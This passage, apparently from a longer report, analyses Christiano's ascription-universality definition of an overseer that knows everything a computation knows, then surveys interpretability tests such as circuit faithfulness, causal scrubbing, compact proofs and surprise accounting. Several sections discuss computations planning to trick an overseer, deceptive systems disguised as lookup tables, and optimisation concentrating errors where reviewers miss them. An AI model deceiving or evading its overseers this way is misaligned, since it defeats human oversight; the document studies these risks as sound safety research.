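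Suppose s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1. An overseer that sees both signals starts from even odds that X is 1, multiplies them by 3 to 7 for s₁ and by 9 to 1 for s₂, and gets odds of 27 to 7, or a probability of 0.794. A judge who learns this estimate and the computation's estimate of 0.3 also expects 0.794, as dominance requires. An overseer that sees only s₂ estimates 0.9. A judge who learns that estimate and the computation's 0.3 can work out both signals and expects 0.794 rather than 0.9, so dominance fails.

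| s₁ | s₂ | Probability of this pair | Computation | Overseer with both signals | Overseer with s₂ only | Judge, after hearing the computation and either overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.955 | 0.9 | 0.955 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.794 | 0.9 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.206 | 0.1 | 0.206 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The overseer with only s₂ is still much more accurate than the computation, with an average squared error of 0.09 compared with 0.21. Seeing s₁ as well would lower the overseer's error only to 0.084. The overseer is also well calibrated. A judge who heard only its estimate of 0.9 would expect 0.9, which is the average of 0.955 and 0.794 weighted by how often each case occurs. So neither average accuracy nor calibration shows that the overseer is missing s₁.

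The missing information could matter a great deal. If X = 1 means that a design is safe, this overseer puts the risk at 10%, but given the computation's information it would be 21%. The computation is less accurate than the overseer about designs in general, but it contains information about this one that the overseer lacks.

### What the judge may learn

Christiano describes a nice property as one that is simple to define and "open in the product topology", with the two tables of beliefs viewed as infinite lists of numbers. Adam Shimi interprets this to mean that Φ may depend on only finitely many expectations. A condition on one number is open if it still holds after any small enough change to the number, such as lying strictly between 0.79 and 0.80. In the product topology, the basic open conditions combine finitely many of these and leave every other entry in the tables free. The judge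 could therefore learn the overseer's estimates of a thousand quantities to a few decimal places, but not the whole table exactly.

Shimi notes that an open property can also consist of infinitely many alternatives, such as "the overseer gives at least one of these infinitely many statements a probability above 0.9". One true alternative is still enough to confirm the property, so whenever an open property holds, someone could establish that it does from finitely many entries.

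Shimi also thinks Christiano meant "continuous" where he wrote "open", because Christiano mentions continuity shortly afterwards. Shimi treats Φ as a function that takes the two tables and returns 0 or 1. If the function is continuous, the tables for which it returns 0 form an open set, and so do those for which it returns 1. A finite number of entries would then be enough to establish either answer.

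Taken literally, this correction is too strict. We can gradually blend any table of beliefs into any other, and a continuous function that returns only 0 or 1 can't jump from one value to the other along the way. Φ would have to return the same answer for every pair of tables, so the judge would learn nothing from it. A simple fix is to let Φ return any number from 0 to 1, so that "the estimate is about 0.8" can be true to a degree.

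Christiano wants continuity because X might depend on the overseer's own beliefs. Suppose X is 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Every estimate is then wrong, and a judge who learned the exact estimate would know X and reject the estimate. *Logical Induction* (2016) discusses a sentence of this kind. It describes logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute longer. The paper proves that logical inductors trust their own future beliefs, but the theorem uses continuous functions because it would be false with sharp thresholds. If a logical inductor learns that its future self will give the paradoxical sentence a probability of exactly 0.5, its own probability becomes very low. If it learns only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, its own is roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the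 Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as trust based on "limited-precision access" to the later beliefs.

Limited precision helps only if the judge can't tell which side of 0.5 the overseer's estimate is on. "Between 0.4 and 0.5" is an open condition, and a judge who learned that the estimate met it would know that X is 1. So openness alone doesn't remove the paradox. Christiano says that he isn't sure his condition is exactly right, and that quantities related to the behaviour of 𝔼₁ or 𝔼₂ make it particularly tricky.

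### An overseer unsure of its own beliefs

Problems can also arise without a paradox. Philosophers have long studied a similar rule, called Reflection, under which you adopt an expert's opinions once you learn what they are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rule fails for "modest" experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the expert ones.

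In one of their examples, an expert's opinions depend on which of two possibilities, a and b, is true. The expert assigns probability 0.7 to a if a is true, and 0.4 if b is true. Suppose the expert is an overseer, and X is 1 if a is true and 0 otherwise. A judge who learns that the overseer's estimate is about 0.7 can be certain that X is 1, but dominance requires the judge's expectation of X to be 0.7. Giving the judge less precise information doesn't help here, because 0.7 and 0.4 are far enough apart that a rough estimate still reveals which possibility is true.

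An overseer made of people would probably be modest, meaning uncertain about its own answers, because nobody in a large tree of humans could state every answer the whole tree would give. Christiano's condition would have to exclude questions about the tree's own answers or tolerate some disagreement on them.

Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with a weaker principle called Total Trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate must become at least t. This is equivalent to preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions rather than your own, and to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you on every reasonable measure. In the example above, Total Trust holds for a judge who starts out 50% confident of a. When the judge learns that the overseer's estimate is at least 0.7, the judge's own estimate rises to 1.

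Total Trust alone would be too weak for Christiano's purpose. *Local Trust*, a post based on the same paper, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose 75% forecasts come true 70% of the time. You would do better betting with her probabilities than with your own initial ones, but better still combining her forecasts with what you know about her. Similarly, a judge with no other information totally trusts the estimates of X made by the overseer that sees only s₂, although the computation has a signal that could improve them.

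We could instead require Total Trust to hold after the judge has learned the computation's output. The overseer with only s₂ would then fail, because a judge who knows that the output is 0.3 and learns that the overseer's estimate is at least 0.9 arrives at only 0.794. The overseer with both signals would pass. This kind of condition might allow for modest overseers while still ruling out those who are missing information. But Dorst and colleagues assume a finite set of possibilities, so their results don't automatically apply to Christiano's infinite tables.

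### Overseers that grow with the computation

To build ascription universality from dominance, Christiano first fixes a language for questioning the overseer, such as English with arbitrarily large compound terms. Some questions may be impossible to express in this language, but we can still infer part of what the overseer believes about them from its answers to other questions. An overseer "epistemically dominates" a computation C if its answers dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. The equation must therefore hold, from one judge's standpoint, for every reasonable procedure, every X and every nice Φ.

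No fixed overseer can know at least as much as every computation, since some larger computation could always factorise longer numbers. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, with one member, A[C], for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if every A[C] epistemically dominates its C, meaning that it knows at least as much as C does.

This would be easy to achieve, but not very useful, if A[C] could be enormously larger than C. When a reader asked how much larger it should be, Christiano said he hopes that HCH with a budget of kn, for some constant k greater than 1, can dominate HCH with a budget of n. Either the larger version would have advice, or both versions would have a perfect optimiser, an arrangement he calls max-HCH.

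The size of k matters if overseers need overseers of their own. Ten layers of overseers would multiply the budget by 1,024 if k is 2, but by only about 2.6 if k is 1.1. Christiano would like A[A[C]], the overseer of the overseer, to be only slightly larger than A[C].

He distinguishes idealised overseers from practical ones. An idealised overseer A[C] depends only on the complexity of the computation C, so two equally complex computations have the same overseer. For instance, A[C] might be a debate between perfect debaters, with more rounds for more complex computations. This use of debate has roots in complexity theory.

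Another idealised overseer uses HCH to score, for each question, every possible piece of advice about as long as C's description, and then to answer the question using the highest-scoring advice. Advice of this length can describe C itself. But if C's description is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹ pieces of advice to score, so nobody could carry out this search. The idealised version shows whether HCH could make good use of the best advice, without addressing how to find it.

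A practical A[C] can use C as a hint. If C trains a neural network, A[C] might be a debate whose debaters train alongside the network, share its weights and activations, and can refer to individual examples in its training data. It might also be HCH with interpretability tools for working out what the network computes and relating that to the training data. The hint makes the overseer's search much easier, but someone has to build the overseer for that particular computation.

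Christiano doesn't expect any practical overseer to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He therefore asks whether a procedure would work with perfect optimisation, and separately whether shared weights and interpretability tools are good enough to replace it. He thinks none of the practical proposals is plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. The idealised ones also need to restrict what the humans see, because people given arbitrarily complicated inputs are likely to behave badly.

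### Whose trust counts?

A judge can fully trust an overseer and still be wrong. Christiano accepts this, since nobody could guarantee that A[C] will be better informed on every question. He argues that the judge's trust is still what people need to decide whether to rely on an overseer. If C produces a plan to trick A[C], a judge for whom A[C] is universal doesn't expect the plan to succeed.

"Doesn't expect" means more than assigning a probability below 50%, which is how one reader asked whether to interpret it. Suppose A[C] puts the probability that C's proposal will cause harm at 1%. The judge then learns that C, on some reasonable reading, is confident that harm will follow. Under dominance, the judge's probability stays at 1%, because A[C] has already used any information that C's confidence provides. C could still succeed by luck, for instance if it relies on an assumption that A[C]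 considers silly but that turns out to be true.

C might also exploit a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as being too optimistic about a certain kind of activity. Christiano replies that A[C] would also know about the flaw, and that if it kept reasoning the same way, it would in some sense endorse doing so.

Shimi first took Christiano's argument to mean that a risk doesn't matter as long as humans can't see it, and he strongly disagreed. Hubinger pointed out that the judge must fail to see the risk no matter what finite information the judge receives about the beliefs of A[C] and C. Shimi found this much more reassuring, and concluded that no amount of research would then convince us that the risk existed. That conclusion is too strong, because Φ covers only the beliefs of A[C] and C. If a compound explodes in a laboratory test, and neither A[C] nor C had any idea that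 it would, the test can change the judge's mind even though dominance held.

The definition also requires the overseer to know everything the judge knows. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he does. One reader of the post gave an example in which X is a random number the judge has just thought of. The judge knows X and the overseer doesn't, so the equation fails even if the overseer knows everything the computation knows.

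The reader proposed comparing the judge's beliefs before and after hearing from the computation:

𝔼[X | 𝔼₁[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼₁[X], Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

This condition requires that once the judge knows the overseer's estimate of X, learning more about the two tables doesn't change the judge's expectation of X. The secret number is no longer a problem, because the judge knows it throughout. But Christiano found a counterexample. Let Z[0] and Z[1] be two bits that the overseer and the computation both know and the judge doesn't. Let Y be a bit that only the judge knows, and let X be Z[Y], so Y determines which of the two bits X copies.

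Suppose Y = 1, Z[0] = 0 and Z[1] = 1. The overseer doesn't know which bit X copies, so it gives X a probability of 0.5. The judge learns from this that the bits differ, but not which one is 1, so it also expects 0.5. If the judge then learns that the computation believes Z[1] is 1, its expectation of X rises to 1. The proposed condition fails, although the overseer also knew that Z[1] is 1 and would have said so if asked.

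In this case the judge could tell the overseer that Y = 1. That won't work in general, because people know far more than they can write down. Christiano says that people can use some of their knowledge and know-how only when they can consider large amounts of material at once. If he restricts the humans in HCH to small, safe inputs, they can't use some of that knowledge and know-how, and HCH may stop being universal from the perspective of an unrestricted person.

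Christiano could evaluate the restricted HCH from an equally restricted perspective, but a judge who knows less may miss a danger. A reader objected that it makes no sense to feel safe because an ignorant judge feels safe. Christiano replied with the example of someone who is convinced that, if they knew little chemistry, they would expect an AI system to produce good outcomes. He thinks this person should be fairly happy overall, although the system might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist could have predicted.

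This reply is reasonable if the dangers are spread over many subjects and chemistry accounts for few of them. It is much weaker if the system designs chemicals, or if some process favours plans whose dangers lie in what the judge doesn't know. Christiano says that a good definition would not require this argument, although he sees some merit in limited perspectives for mathematical proofs, where it would be too hard to include everything a person knows.

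If engineers at Google build an overseer that is universal from their own perspective, they can conclude that their AI system serves its users reasonably well, but users with different beliefs might not agree. Christiano compares this to any other product that Google's engineers design with good intentions, and adds that the engineers can build a system that defers to its users' beliefs in a disagreement.

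### Searching for a computation that fools the overseer

Suppose the overseer gives each of 1,000 designs a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and this estimate is accurate for a design chosen at random. About ten of the designs will be flawed. If a search process favours flawed designs, it may well select one of those ten, so the 1% estimate no longer applies to its selection.

AI developers have reason to worry about this kind of selection even if nobody intends it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses using AI agents for alignment research, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, if training penalises mistakes that reviewers notice, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those they miss. The agents may also make the same mistakes as one another,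 because they share weights, data and training methods.

Christiano proposes treating the whole search, including the final selection, as the computation C. If the search tends to select flawed designs because something in it responds to the flaws, a reasonable procedure may be able to ascribe information about those flaws to the search. A[C] then has to match that information. The drawback is that the overseer must keep up with everything that went into the search, which for a neural network means all of training.

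Hubinger approaches the same issue differently in *Nuances with ascription universality*, which draws on points made by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. He imagines an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers, then replaces it with a lookup table that lists the system's output for every input. The table does no reasoning, so an overseer that looked only for internal reasoning would find nothing wrong with it. But its outputs are just as deceptive as the original system's. Hubinger thinks something similar could happen when one AI system trains another to imitate it.

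Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, and that the important question is whether the overseer can dominate the training process that produced it. This answers the objection to the definition, but Hubinger's practical point remains: even if researchers could make everything inside a finished network transparent, they might have no guarantee of universality unless they could do the same for its training.

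Hubinger's version of the definition compares a system's stated beliefs with other beliefs one could ascribe to the same system. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, though a little harder to use in his arguments, and mentioned that Geoffrey Irving called a similar property "belief closure". Hubinger's version measures honesty more directly but doesn't require much competence. A smoke alarm could satisfy it, because its stated belief that there is or isn't smoke contains everything it has detected. But a smoke alarm would be useless for overseeing a language model, so an overseer must also pass a comparison with other computations.

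### Which parts remain informal

The largest gap in Christiano's definition is still the notion of a reasonable ascription procedure. He also gives only a rough description of a nice property and doesn't say which measure of complexity should determine the size of A[C].

The judge's expectations also need a more careful definition. Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every mathematical truth, so a judge who followed it perfectly would know the factors of every number and the output of every computation that halts. The overseer must know whatever the judge knows, so it would have to know all of this too. The judge must therefore be a limited reasoner who can be unsure whether 113327 is prime. Logical inductors give such uncertainty a precise mathematical form, but the guarantees about their beliefs hold only in the long run, and a judge has to decide about a particular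 system at a particular time.

Christiano hopes that a better definition won't depend on a judge. He thinks the way to get one is probably to define justified belief directly. But in his view philosophers have not made enough progress on this for his purposes, and he sees no obvious place to start. He expects the current definition to change before anyone has a system that satisfies it.

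## How are explanations of networks tested now, and what do the tests leave out?

Christiano's definition is still too informal to apply to a real network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study weights and activations to find out how a network computes its outputs, do have tests they can run. They usually choose a behaviour first and then check whether an explanation accounts for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its standards as still evolving and proposes a common framework for evaluation.

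### Removing everything outside the explanation

The simplest test is to disable every part of the network that an explanation omits and see whether the rest still works. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues attributed this behaviour to a part of the network, called a circuit, that contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Attention heads move information from one word's position to another's. Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

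They measured performance by F, the average amount by which the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one. The whole model M has F(M) = 3.56. To test the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely its performance matches the whole model's, they ran the circuit C alone, replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. F(C) differed from F(M) by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

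A faithful circuit can still omit a lot. When Wang and colleagues disabled the main heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every set K of components in the circuit, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small, where C ∖ K and M ∖ K are the circuit and the model without K.

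Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a few. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences. But when they built K one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, they found sets with differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. The explanation is therefore incomplete even for this one kind of sentence.

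The remaining criterion, minimality, tests whether the explanation includes unnecessary components. A component passes if, for some set K of other components, removing it along with K has a clearly different effect from removing K alone. Every component passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's score.

Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit that lacks the backup heads. Its performance differed from the model's by only 0.1, so judged by faithfulness alone, this less complete explanation was at least as good as the larger circuit.

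All these scores come from sentences that the researchers generated from 15 templates. The circuit also helped them predict how the model would behave outside the templates. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they expected a sentence that also repeats "Mary" to confuse it. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% without the extra "Mary". However, some heads behaved in ways the original analysis didn't cover, and Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens on these sentences.

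Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers disable components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices researchers have to make, such as whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or its value on another input. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

A circuit's score also depends on the sentences used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for automatically discovered circuits that contain 5% of the connections in GPT-2. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Because 0.07 is already a poor score, this result can't show how well a good explanation would work on other kinds of sentences.

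### Swapping activations that should not matter

Setting an activation to zero, or to its average, can put a network into a state it never normally enters. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed using the activation's value on a different input instead. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, where Wang and colleagues also worked.)

Suppose somebody claims that a network reads three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to this hypothesis, activation A records the check on the first number, B records the check on the second, and nothing else matters. If the input is (5, 6, 7), we can replace A with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. We can take B from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and every other activation from inputs chosen at random. In causal scrubbing, researchers make all the permitted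 swaps at once, working back from the output to the input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. The researchers believed that certain heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while another checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They tested combinations of three claims about how this works, scoring performance from 0% (the level when the correct answers are shuffled) to 100% (the original network's level). Testing one pair of claims recovered 88% of performance and testing another pair recovered 84%, but testing all three together recovered only 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

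They also studied induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The standard account of how attention heads do this recovered 35% of performance. Their revised account, which allowed for more routes by which information reaches these heads, recovered 86%.

A high score doesn't rule out serious omissions. For example, we could test the hypothesis that the label of the dog classifier described earlier depends only on the curve, using a dataset of photographs without stickers. The sticker activation s is 0 in every photograph, so swapping it changes nothing, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. The test also wouldn't reveal that the hypothesis omits the activation r. When we swap in the curve activation c from another photograph, its value reflects everything that led to it, including the correction for that photograph's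 lighting, so c is still accurate. We would test the role of r only if the hypothesis broke the computation of c into steps. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that treats the whole network as one step gets a perfect score without explaining how the network works.

Redwood Research describes another way for an incomplete hypothesis to pass. A network may use a rule of thumb along with components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, those components only hurt performance, so scrubbing them improves it and can hide the damage from other omissions. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that would change the score most. This would force researchers to include every mechanism that affects the chosen behaviour, although they could still ignore mechanisms that affect only other behaviours.

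One of the authors, Buck Shlegeris, later wrote that the main contribution of causal scrubbing was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months afterwards. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. A reader replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several small networks, including one that does modular arithmetic.

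Shlegeris recommended judging techniques by their performance on practical tasks. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test. They found unexpected behaviour in language models, edited the prompts, and had AI agents predict the effect of each edit. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. Tests like this measure something an overseer needs, but an explanation could pass while omitting anything the chosen edits don't affect.

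### Proofs that cover every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible sequences are few enough to check them all, and the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of them on average.

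Each network has a single attention head. It gives every number in the sequence a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies that number to the output.

This understanding makes a much shorter proof possible. For example, in the sequence 5, 20, 60, 31, the last number has a special role because the network produces its answer there. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain 60, 31 and at most one of the other numbers, it must also be right on this one. So they only have to check sequences with at most three different numbers. They call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Their shorter, "subcubic" proofs also rely on approximations, such as treating the head's attention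 as if it depended only on a number's size.

Wherever a proof doesn't calculate something exactly, it has to assume the worst. This makes the guaranteed accuracy lower than the true accuracy:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures missing understanding by counting the numbers we would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The brute-force proof uses no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

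Other subcubic proofs of about the same length guaranteed almost nothing, so a short proof isn't necessarily a good one. Among proofs of one type, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention really did depend almost entirely on a number's size. This suggests that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound at the same proof length.

The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, they had to allow for the errors in all three combining in the worst way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

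These proofs cover every possible input, a clear advance on testing circuits with 15 sentence templates. But a network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 sequences, and accuracy is only one fact about a network. If one of these networks also recorded whether the four numbers were in ascending order, but didn't use this in its answer, a perfectly tight proof of its accuracy could leave that out.

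### Counting the surprise that remains

ARC funded this research but doubts that proofs can work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to exclude every possible interaction between a network's parts, including unexpected coincidences. For instance, mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although a tenth is the obvious estimate if the digits have no special pattern. ARC wants explanations to make estimates like this one, by assuming that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. For the same networks, an explanation of this kind gave estimates much closer to their true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

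Without proofs, ARC compares explanations by adding the surprise in each explanation to the surprise that remains once we accept it, and measures both in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one input is TRUE, and a NOT gate reverses a value. The top half of the circuit combines the eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates. The bottom half does the same with another seven gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. Some of the connections have NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

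With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. We can reduce it by noticing that the last gate is an OR. Specifying the gate takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output falls to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Including the bit for the gate, the total is now 107.25 bits.

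Next we compare the 15 pairs of matching connections in the two halves. In the eight pairs at the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate, and in the other seven pairs either both have one or neither does. The halves therefore begin with opposite values, a correlation of −1. If we assume that the AND and OR gates are random, each of the three layers of gates halves the correlation, leaving −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both its inputs are FALSE is then (1 − 0.125)/4 instead of 1/4, so it outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. This barely lowers the total, because stating the pattern takes 15 bits, almost as many as it saves.

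Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. This and the pattern of NOT gates make the bottom half the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

| What we have noticed | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
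| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, adding a reversed copy and joining the two with an OR gate, so there is nothing else to find except an accidental pattern. More generally, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with how much optimisation produced the phenomenon. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this measure, a list of the facts a network has memorised explains its answers well enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

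However, the 23-bit explanation doesn't include what the top half computes. It shows that the two halves always disagree, but not which one is TRUE for a given input. To work that out, we would also need the top half's seven AND or OR choices and its 14 choices about NOT gates, which take another 21 bits. Those bits don't count in an explanation's favor under surprise accounting, because they don't make the constant output any less surprising. An explanation can therefore remove all the surprise from a phenomenon and still leave out most of the computation behind it.

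### Several explanations of one network

Many different explanations of the same behaviour can score perfectly on every input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations, and they found tens of thousands with perfect scores.

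They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate whose values fit the unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might implement it. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

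Larger networks made the problem worse. When the search started from circuits, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They also doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because having one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

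Part of the ambiguity comes from turning numbers into yes-or-no values. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of two input bits, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. Both descriptions correctly state what someone could read from the activation, though perhaps only one is part of the algorithm we have in mind.

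That makes the result less damaging for universal explanations than for the search for a network's one true algorithm. Christiano's overseer has to match every reasonable set of beliefs, so it would need to know both readings. But a researcher who has found one of the 45,543 interpretations has little reason to think it includes the others.

Méloux and colleagues suggest causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one, as one stricter standard. It requires the simple model to account for every state of the detailed one, or to justify leaving parts out. Geiger (2025) shows that causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and many other methods can be expressed in this theory's terms, so researchers might be able to tighten their existing tests instead of replacing them.

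### Matching the steps of a computation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think a correct explanation exists. They assume that a trained network already contains implicit explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. The ideal one, which they call the ur-explanation, describes how the network computes its outputs using the structures it learned in training. They argue that the ur-explanation is unique. The XOR experiments don't refute this, since a single correct explanation could exist even if current tests can't distinguish it from other explanations.

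Wang and colleagues compared outputs, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match the steps in between too. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to a network, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. In the dog classifier, an explanation without r would fail because it would have nothing to compare with r, but one without s would still pass if no photograph in the distribution had a sticker.

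A copy of the network would match every activation, but we would learn nothing from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that helps people understand it. A zip file, for example, compresses its contents without making them easier to understand. This requirement depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. ARC doesn't need the conjecture, because ARC's explanations are for an algorithm to use.

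*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) examines when two networks have the same explanation, without writing that explanation out. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, they change parts of a network that don't affect the behaviour under study, producing variants with the same interpretation. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the variant's are more similar in s of 2n comparisons, the two networks' "congruity" is 1 − |s/n − 1|. Congruity is 1 if the variant's are more similar half the time, so that the other network is no easier to tell apart from the original than a variant is, and 0 if the variant's are always more similar.

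They tested the measure on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

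On the task with Mary and John, congruity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 language models and 0.92 among Pythia language models, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the measure is reliable, researchers could explain a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

However, they could do so only for that task. Sun and Toneva define a task as a subset of the possible inputs, and two models that pick the right name in the same way may differ in everything else they have learned. The method also requires researchers to know which parts of each network don't matter. They usually learn this from the kinds of circuit analysis that gave such ambiguous results on XOR.

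### What a universal criterion would have to add

Each of these tests fixes in advance which inputs count, what the explanation has to account for, or both:

| Test | Inputs | What the explanation must account for |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, completeness, minimality | Sentences from chosen templates | The difference between two output scores |
| Causal scrubbing | A chosen dataset | The average of one chosen quantity |
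| Compact proofs | Every input | Accuracy |
| Surprise accounting | Every input, in ARC's example | One chosen phenomenon |
| Explanatory faithfulness | A chosen distribution | The activations at every layer |
| Interpretive equivalence | A chosen task | Whether two networks share an interpretation |

A universal criterion would have to leave the choice of photographs and the choice of quantity open until the explanation is complete. If we know in advance that the test will use only photographs without stickers, or will measure only the label, we can omit everything else without doing worse on the test. If somebody else could choose the photographs and the quantity afterwards, we would have to include both s and r. Averaging over every possible photograph wouldn't be enough, because if one in a million has a sticker, an explanation that ignores stickers is still almost perfect on average.

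The criterion must also exclude a bare copy of the weights. We could do this by limiting the computation needed to get answers from the explanation. For example, the matching sampling principle allows the estimator no more computing time than random sampling would need. A limit on length won't work, since a universal explanation may have to be as long as the network. The limit on computation applies only to using an explanation. Finding one may be much harder, and even the search for a small circuit can be computationally intractable.

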